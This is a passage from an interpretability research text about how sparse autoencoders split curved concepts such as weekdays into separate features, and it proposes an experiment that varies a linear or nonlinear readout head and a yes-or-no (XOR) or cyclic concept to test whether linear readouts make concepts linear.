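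An investigator who examined only one of these weekday features would see what looks like an ordinary yes-or-no concept, "Tuesday", and couldn't tell from it that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this also explains why steering a single feature often works badly, since moving along its direction takes the hidden state off the curve.

Features that each capture part of a concept can sometimes be grouped back together. The most successful approaches grouped features by whether they were active together unusually often or unusually rarely. Grouping them by the similarity of their vectors, as Engels and colleagues had done, didn't recover the correct groups. This comparison used only three features each for weekdays, colours and temperature, but it suggests that Engels and colleagues may have found so few circles partly because of their grouping method.

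Planted yes-or-no concepts can't reveal whether a sparse autoencoder splits curved concepts into several features, because a concept with two values has no curve to split. An autoencoder could have one perfect feature for every planted concept in a benchmark and still split natural concepts such as dates and colours.

### A crossed experiment

The comparisons of planting methods can't isolate the effect of a linear readout, because all their models were trained through one. Saurez and colleagues trained a transformer with a nonlinear head, but only on one cyclic task and without a matching model that had a linear head. A more informative experiment would vary the head and the type of concept independently, then probe each model at several layers.

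The experimenters would train copies of one pretrained language model to predict a label, updating the whole model. Half of the copies would have a linear head, and the other half a small MLP head with no direct linear path from input to output. Within each half, some copies would learn a yes-or-no concept and others a cyclic one. Each combination would need several random starting points, since the circle in Saurez and colleagues' experiment appeared in only some runs.

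The yes-or-no concept should be nonlinear before training, because the experiment tests whether training makes it linear. One candidate is whether a text is either in French or about cooking, but not both (an XOR). Before training, the experimenters would need to confirm that, at the chosen layers, a nonlinear probe can detect the concept while a linear probe does little better than chance.

If a linear head succeeds, a linear probe at the layer it reads must succeed too, so the informative measurements are at the layer that the nonlinear head reads, and several layers earlier with both heads. The table shows the AUROC that each hypothesis predicts for a linear probe for the XOR.

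| Hypothesis | Nonlinear head, at the layer it reads | Linear head, earlier layers | Nonlinear head, earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear head makes the concept linear in earlier layers too | About 0.5 | Near 1 | About 0.5 |
| A linear head makes the concept linear only at the layer it reads | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Training on the label makes the concept linear with either head | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

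The first result would support the objection most strongly. The second would mean that the linear form is real but local, so researchers could largely avoid it by probing earlier layers. The third would show that learning the label matters more than the type of head. Actual results would probably fall between these extremes and vary with depth.

For the cyclic concept, the label could be the answer to questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" A linear probe can identify each day even when the days lie on a circle, so its accuracy would reveal little about their arrangement. The experimenters could instead divide the average distance between days that are three apart by the average distance between neighbouring days. This ratio is about 2.2 on a circle and 1 when all days are equally far apart.

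If training with a linear head leads to neural collapse, the ratio should fall toward 1 at the layer the head reads. A linear probe should also explain more than the 66% of variance in the day's number that a circle allows. If the ratio falls just as far with the nonlinear head, prolonged training on separate categories is a more likely cause than the linear readout. If the ratio stays near 2.2 with both heads, the planted concept has kept its natural shape.

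Experimenters should compare models at the same held-out accuracy rather than after the same number of training steps. One head may learn faster, and a model that trains longer after reaching high accuracy may be closer to collapse. Experimenters should also report the loss, because models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in confidence.

Matching salience is harder, because the obvious measure, the distance between the average hidden states for yes and no answers, depends on whether the concept is linear. This distance is zero for an XOR stored as the corners of a square, although a nonlinear probe can read the answer perfectly. If a linear probe separates the two groups perfectly, the distance can't be zero. Matching models on this distance would therefore remove the effect that the experiment is meant to detect.

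A better measure of salience is the variance of the average hidden states for the four combinations of language and topic. If each property shifts the hidden state by 1, in perpendicular directions, this variance is 0.5. Adding a perpendicular direction of length 1 for "French and about cooking" makes the XOR linear and raises the variance to 0.69. Shrinking the first two shifts to 0.79 returns it to 0.5. Two models can therefore have the same salience by this measure while only one of them represents the XOR linearly.

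The experiment also needs a copy of the model that continues ordinary training on the same texts without labels. If the XOR becomes linear in that copy too, exposure to the texts is enough to explain the change. Probes fitted to random labels would show how much each probe can memorise.

These results would isolate the effect of the readout, but the fifth premise also concerns concepts that nobody planted. To test it on those, the experimenters could apply the same probes to natural concepts with known labels, such as those in the sentences Mueller and colleagues generated, and compare the results with those for planted concepts of similar salience. If the premise is right, the gap between nonlinear and linear probes should be larger for the natural concepts. A similar gap for both would count against the premise, at least for concepts as simple as those tested.
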